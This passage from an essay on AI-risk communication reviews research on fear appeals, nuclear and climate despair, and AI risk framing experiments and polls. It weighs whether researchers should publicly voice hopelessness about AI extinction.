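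Even Coxon's request was only for lab researchers, whom he asked to think about their jobs and call for different conditions. There are a few thousand of them, and his thread had more than 110 million views. A nurse or a bus driver who read it was told that AI might kill her by 2030, but not what she could do about it. A hopeful speaker may still leave most listeners without hope, because their sense of efficacy depends on what they themselves can do.

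### What people do when they are frightened

The psychologist Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why frightening messages work only sometimes. In her account, listeners first ask whether the threat is serious and whether it could happen to them. If not, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they become afraid and ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

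If she answers yes, she deals with the danger, for example by buying a smoke alarm. If she answers no, she deals with her fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists the usual ways of doing this, including avoiding the subject, playing down the threat and rejecting the message. On this model, a researcher who convinces people that AI will kill them and that they can't stop it should expect many of them to stop listening or dismiss him as a crank.

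The main test of such ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Most of the experiments compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, then measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was fairly small, at 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. The average person who saw the frightening message was further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

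The messages worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action was effective or that people could manage it, as Witte's model predicts. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages without such a statement were weaker on average but didn't backfire, contrary to the model's stronger prediction. They identified no circumstances in which frightening people did harm. Messages that mentioned death also didn't have the effects that a rival theory about fear of mortality had predicted.

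Results varied widely between experiments. The table shows five from their list that compared weak and strong statements about efficacy. A minus sign means the frightening message did worse than the comparison. These five were chosen to show the range, and the typical result is less dramatic.

| Subject of the message | People in each comparison | Effect with no or weak efficacy statement | Effect with efficacy statement |
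|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 277 and 278 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Bulimia | 22 and 22 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| HIV | 124 and 124 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| Tetanus vaccination | 45 and 47 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Exercise | 40 and 40 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

The first three fit the model and the last two don't. With samples this small, some of the difference is bound to be luck.

Researchers have disagreed about fear appeals for decades, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. A smaller meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok in 2013 reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than Tannenbaum and colleagues did. Part of the difficulty is that changing what people say is easier than changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies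 measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening message made no difference.

The experiments also dealt with dangers very different from superintelligence. They date from 1962 to 2014, according to University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), and most were about health. Fear worked better when the message asked for something people could do once, such as having an injection. But a listener who does everything an AI campaigner asks will still be in as much danger as a neighbour who did nothing. The finding that frightening messages don't backfire is therefore reassuring about messages in general, but weak evidence about despair. Even the experimental messages with no efficacy statement usually concerned a danger that people knew how to avoid.

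### Frightening people who are already afraid

Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti made a related objection in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1986. They accepted that the scariest messages usually got the greatest response in experiments, but pointed out that the audiences were mostly relaxed students. By then, they thought, most Americans knew how terrible a nuclear war would be and were working hard not to think about it. Graphic warnings might get unworried people to take a precaution, such as buying a smoke alarm, but they are beside the point for people who are already frightened.

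Activists called Helen Caldicott's description of a local nuclear explosion the "bombing run". Jane Wales, who ran the doctors' group that Caldicott had revived, said she knew the bombing run's time was over when somebody interrupted it one evening to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

Sandman and Valenti wanted campaigners to rely on anger, love, hope and small first actions. They were honest to call their claim that frightening speeches do harm a "wager", because researchers can't ethically terrify people to test it. Two experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' list are consistent with their view. The HIV study in the table took place in Namibia, where people were already very frightened of the disease, and the frightening messages had almost no effect. In a 1965 study about nuclear fallout shelters, a threat to the listener backfired (−0.52), a threat to his family worked well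 (0.84) and a threat to the nation had no effect (0.01), but each of those groups had fewer than 30 men.

They also cited a 1983 survey by Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw that compared antinuclear activists with the general public. The activists thought nuclear war was more likely and worried about it more, but they were also more likely to believe it could be prevented. The survey doesn't show whether this belief led to their activism or resulted from it.

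### Hopeless messages about the climate

Climate change is the closest modern parallel, because most of the harm is still to come and no individual can prevent it. A climate campaigner who replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 wrote that despair had paralysed so many activists that it had become a main threat to the movement. The campaigner added that "the kind of hope that drives action" had turned out not to require optimism.

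In the largest experiment, published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One of them, a set of grim facts meant to make people feel bad, increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any of the others. But the researchers also gave participants a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and none of the interventions made people do more of it, while several made them do less. If AI is similar, frightening posts about it could spread widely without getting many people to do anything difficult.

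Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested hopelessness more directly in 2011. They gave 97 Californian students an article about global warming that ended either with catastrophe or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical of global warming after the catastrophic ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. The increased scepticism is the rejection Witte's model predicts, though a study of 97 students is a weak basis for general advice.

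Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found in 2016 that an optimistic message about progress on carbon emissions made people feel less at risk and less motivated to help.

The most useful climate study for this question may be a 2019 survey of Americans by Jennifer Marlon and colleagues, because it separated two kinds of pessimism. People who doubted that others would do enough tended to support climate policy more strongly, while people who thought humans couldn't affect the outcome tended to support it less. Only the second group had despaired in the sense used here. The survey found a correlation, though, and some people may have become fatalistic because they already disliked the policies.

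Adults worry most about young people. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change, and 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. More than 45% said their feelings about the climate affected their daily lives. Distress was higher among those who thought their governments were failing, so part of it seems to have been about whether action could make a difference. The survey doesn't show how much of the distress came from campaigners' messages and how much from floods and fires.

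### What warnings about AI do

The best experiments on AI tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from other problems. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed some people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The three online experiments had more than 10,000 participants from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH. People who read the catastrophic headlines still worried about problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and worried about them more than about extinction.

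This answers at least the simplest form of a common criticism of people like Hubinger. In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes said cautiously that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and suggests that worry about one danger usually accompanies worry about another, which may be true but is more than the experiment shows. Reading a headline for a minute is very different from spending a year convinced that you will die. Hoes and Gilardi also varied which danger people read about, not whether anyone could do something about it, so we can't infer much about despair from their result.

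In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced "sustained mobilization" because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the story to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work in advocacy and communications, so they know the practical problem well but also have an approach to promote. Their advice may win more support for regulating AI in general, but it is less clear that people worried about their jobs would support the particular rules that might prevent extinction. Parents who worried about strontium in milk were satisfied once nuclear tests moved underground.

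Polls show that Americans were already uneasy about AI before September 2026. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults, 61% said AI poses risks to humanity and 22% disagreed. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of the 5,023 adults it surveyed were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, polled 2,000 adults, and 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe or should never be built. Young people's most immediate worry was work. In a Harvard poll of 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 that autumn, 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects.

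These figures are a baseline for judging Coxon's effect, but a later poll would have to repeat the same question. Even then, the Hugging Face attack or Amodei's essay might have caused any rise. None of the questions measures despair. To measure it, pollsters would need to ask frightened people whether they think anything can be done, as Eberhart's interviewers did in 1946.

It is equally hard to credit the September statements with the political activity around them. Amodei's call for a slower pace and Grassley's attempt to pass his whistleblower bill both came within weeks of Coxon's resignation, but that bill and the Frontier Act were already before Congress. In late August, before Coxon was publicly known, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other technology companies had signed an open letter calling for collective action to prepare for superintelligence, as TheWrap notes. Guido Reichstadter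 had already gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in September 2025 to demand that the company stop. He evidently thought both that the danger was grave and that the company might listen.

### The case for candid despair

A researcher who believes humanity is finished has good reasons to say so without adding a hopeful ending, even though the evidence so far suggests that he should keep quiet, or at least add one.

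The simplest argument for researchers to voice their despair is that hiding it would mislead the public. People decide whether to have children, what to study and whom to vote for partly on what experts tell them about the future. A researcher who privately expects the worst but publicly calls the problem challenging withholds a forecast that could change those decisions. Defenders of Yudkowsky's post also argued that high and low estimates of the chance of doom are both claims about the world, so publishing a high one shouldn't require meeting a stricter standard.

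Managed optimism also carries no information, because nobody can learn anything from researchers who always say there is still time, whether or not they believe it. Coxon complained that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried. If that is right, some of the most frightened people have made the most polished public statements, and the public will trust them less when it finds out.

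Some evidence from medicine supports this. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a new COVID-19 vaccine. Being open about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people any more willing to take it, and it reduced their trust.

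Candour can also improve the work. If everyone in a field has to sound hopeful, people will keep funding plans that even the researchers who proposed them privately think are useless. The reader whom the 2022 post convinced to try to solve alignment wrote that it had helped him realise "we actually have no idea what to do". He might not have realised this from a more tactful version.

This is a strong case for giving an honest estimate, even when it is 90%, but a weaker one for saying that nothing can be done, which is a different claim and needs different evidence. A researcher who has spent ten years on alignment may know better than anyone how far it is from a solution, but he has no special authority on political questions, such as whether governments could agree to stop or whether voters would make them. Much of Yudkowsky's hopelessness in 2022 was about what people would do, since he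 didn't expect them even to try very hard. A year later he was asking governments to act, though his estimate of the danger was no lower.
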